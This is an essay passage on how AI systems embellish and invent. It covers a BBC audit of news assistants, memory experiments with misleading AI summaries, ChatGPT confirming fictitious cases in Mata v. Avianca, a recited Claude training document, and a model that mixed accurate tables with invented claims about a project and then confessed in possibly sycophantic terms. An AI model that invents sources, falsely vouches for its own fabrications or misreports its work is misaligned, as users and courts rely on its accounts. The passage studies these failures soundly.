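| Sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31 |
| Accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information | 20 |

The headline figure of 45% covers more than embellishment. It also includes accurate answers with no source and answers that present opinion as fact. Gemini's rate was 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing. Even the 20% for accuracy includes both invented information and information that was merely outdated. For example, some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

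An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, came closer to counting embellishments. The assistants had access to the BBC's website, and 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. An invented quotation is a serious addition because readers assume that words in quotation marks are someone else's.

The graders worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were supposed to use. This helped them spot distorted stories, but it also gave them an interest in the result, since assistants compete with broadcasters for readers. The answers in the larger audit date from May and June 2025, so the rates are for assistants that their developers have since replaced.

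### Summaries of an event the reader has seen

Hospitals and newsrooms often rely on someone who knows the original to catch errors in a summary. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how well this works when the original is an event the reader has watched. They used two short animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

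SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of two animated clips, with instructions to be factual and invent nothing. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Nineteen left out the collision shown in the clip, and 12 added something that wasn't there, such as another pedestrian or vehicle. Two clips and one prompt are too few to give a general error rate for video summaries.

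In the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later. They read a summary, then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip. The researchers had edited the AI-written summaries so that some described the right sign and others the wrong one. Among the 328 people whose answers counted, those with an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those with a misleading summary, which is slightly worse than guessing.

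A simple model, which is not part of the study, helps to interpret the gap of 39 percentage points. Let m be the share of people who remember the sign and answer correctly whatever the summary contains, s the share who follow the summary, and g the share who guess. If the shares are the same in both groups, then:

m + s + g/2 = 0.836

m + g/2 = 0.448

Because m, s and g add up to 1, the solution is about 28% who remember, 39% who follow the summary and 33% who guess. The model is crude, but it shows that the gap combines help from accurate summaries with harm from misleading ones. The experiment compared only these two kinds of summary, so it can't show how people would have done with no summary.

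SmarterArticles concludes that a wrong summary can overwrite a memory. Some people's memories may well have changed, but others may never have noticed the sign and just believed the summary. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised this objection to similar experiments in 1985. The distinction matters little for someone checking a summary, because they miss the error in both cases.

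Sim and colleagues gave people the summary just before the test, which probably made the effect larger. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran experiments with the same two signs and 1,242 participants, and found that misleading information misled people more just before the test than immediately after the event. But a police officer who checks an AI-drafted report before signing it is in much the same position as the participants in Sim's study.

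The wrong sign replaced one that people had seen, so anyone who remembered the original could notice the conflict. An addition may not conflict with anything the reader remembers. If a user wrote the note about M. Delorme last week, they would easily notice if a reply moved the Eiffel Tower to Lyon. But a mention of works in Lille would not contradict the note, and the user might assume it came from a family document they had read years ago.

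An experiment shows that people can come to remember such additions. In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of those who had heard "smashed" reported seeing broken glass, though the film showed none, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit".

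Flawed summaries misled people in the new experiment even though their memory of the event was generally good. They were 96.6% accurate, for example, about whether the scene took place by day or at night. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the effect was the same whether people believed that a model or a person had written the summary, and neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it made a difference.

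Shoppers' reactions to AI summaries of customer reviews may help explain this. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants distrusted the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. Yet the summary influenced them more than the reviews about twice as often as their rankings indicated. More warnings would do little for readers who already distrust summaries but don't notice their influence.

Pat Pataranutaporn, who has run three related experiments, explains in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* that "people don't usually question their own memory." One of the experiments used a written article instead of a video, and false details from an AI conversation again led to false memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. A user checking a summary therefore needs the original open alongside it.

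### Court cases that ChatGPT confirmed

A well-documented case proves that a behaviour occurs and shows users what to look out for. It can't show how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. It can rarely show the cause, since people seldom rerun the session with one thing changed.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline over an injury. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT for decisions supporting this argument. Six of the decisions the lawyers cited did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel described Schwartz's exchanges with ChatGPT in a June 2023 sanctions order.

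Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized for the confusion and said the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said the other cases were real. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them, so the court ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, and they submitted text that ChatGPT had written.

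Each of these answers came from the same model as the original invention, so they only look like corroboration. The version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used could not search a legal database, so its statement about Westlaw and LexisNexis was another unsupported detail. Its "yes" was therefore no better evidence than the one about M. Delorme, and asking again could not make it more reliable.

The text of *Varghese* named real appeals judges as its authors and cited some real decisions alongside others that did not exist. A careful reader could still have noticed that something was wrong. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the decision begins as a lawsuit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight.

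Castel fined Schwartz, their firm, and a colleague who had signed the filings a total of $5,000. In his order, he put much of the blame on the lawyers' continuing to stand by the cases after others had questioned them. He didn't treat the use of AI for legal research as improper in itself.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, and by November 2025 it had more than 500 entries. This is a minimum count of such decisions' underlying problem, since a filing is included only if somebody noticed the invented material and a court wrote about it. The number of recorded cases has grown partly because people use AI more and because judges and opponents check filings more closely. To estimate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, a researcher would also need to know how many such filings contain none.

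### A training document recited from memory

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 recited a text of about 14,000 tokens that described its own character and values, although nobody had put the text in its prompt. Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Richard Weiss, who published the text, knew it might be a hallucination. But ten repetitions differed from the original only by one missing parenthetical remark.

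This consistency was good evidence that the model had stored the text, because a model that makes up a long document, with some randomness in its choice of words, is very unlikely to produce the same one again. But consistency doesn't show that the stored text is accurate, since a model that has learned a distorted version can reproduce the distortions just as reliably.

Better evidence came from Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. She confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said that Claude's recitations of it "aren't always completely accurate", although most were "pretty faithful", and that work on the document was continuing. Her statement established that much of the text was recalled, but readers still could not tell which passages, if any, the model had added.

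Anthropic published a constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. It had over 35,000 tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, so it was about two and a half times as long as the recited text. Some commentators compared the two and argued that Opus 4.5 had false memories of the document. They had three main pieces of evidence:

- The recited text used adult content as its first example of something that a business using Claude could allow. The constitution has no such example, and the commentators thought that Anthropic would hardly have written one that conflicted with its own terms of use.
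- The recited text repeatedly mentioned Anthropic's revenue, which the constitution does not.
- Some passages appeared twice, word for word, which would be odd in a finished document.

Others replied that the version used in training may have differed from the published one. Askell's statement that the document was still changing supports this, as does the difference in length. If a passage is missing from the January text, Anthropic could have removed it during revision.

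The objection greatly weakens the argument from missing passages. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Anthropic dropped 30% of the earlier document's examples in the rewrite. A real example would be missing from the constitution 30% of the time, and an invented one perhaps 95% of the time, so an example's absence would raise the odds that it was invented only about threefold. The conflict with the terms of use is stronger evidence, but companies sometimes write drafts that conflict with their own policies. The repeated passages suggest that the recitation was imperfect, which Askell had already acknowledged, but repeating a passage is different from inventing one.

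One commentator proposed that reinforcement learning had shifted the model's memory of the document towards whatever earned higher rewards. This is possible, but a model could also add remarks about revenue because they are common in writing about companies. The methods for tracing an answer's origin need examples whose sources are known, and only Anthropic has the version of this document used in training. Comparing the recitation with that version would show which passages the model added, but not why.

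### Accurate tables with invented explanations

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a case that occurred during work on the paper itself. On 3 September 2026, Sánchez was using Claude Fable 5 to help analyse the project's files. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, along with three unsupported claims:

- It described one of the project's scripts as the generator of the difficult questions, which it wasn't.
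- It stated that the paper had no test with difficult questions, although it did.
- It ranked the attacks that a hostile reviewer might make, based on a description of the study's set of models that it had not checked.

The tone was the same throughout, so the wording did not distinguish the tables from the inventions. The accurate numbers may have made the rest more convincing, much as the correct rivet count makes the claim about M. Delorme more believable. Sánchez noticed that the model's account of the study was inconsistent, challenged it, and checked the source files.

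The model then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," and described the false claims as "statements I invented to sound complete". This admission is weaker evidence than it appears, because it began by agreeing with Sánchez, and a model that tends to agree with its user might also confess to something it hadn't done. The evidence that the claims were false comes from the project's files, but nothing independent supports the stated motive, which may be another embellishment.

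The model may instead have guessed the script's purpose from its name, or confused it with another file during a long session. The session record runs to 7,149 lines, although Sánchez saw no sign that its length had caused the errors. Only reviewers can request the transcript, so other readers have to rely on Sánchez's account. The paper treats the episode as a single observation and doesn't use it to estimate a rate.

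The main experiment in the same paper gives some idea of whether a model's stated confidence would have helped. Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. He gave the models either only the documents that contained the answer or the whole collection. With the whole collection, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers.

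Sánchez reviewed the scoring and found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because a date or an amount was in an unexpected form. A provisional rescoring lowered that figure to about 50%. Either way, a user who checked only the answers that a model was unsure about would miss many of the errors.

Sánchez recommends that each statement come with a "receipt", a pointer to a specific place in a file that someone else can check. With a receipt, anyone could have quickly caught the false claim about the script by reading the code. The ranking of likely attacks would have been harder to check, because each attack might follow sensibly from the model's description of the study. A reader would have to trace the whole analysis back to that description to find the mistake.
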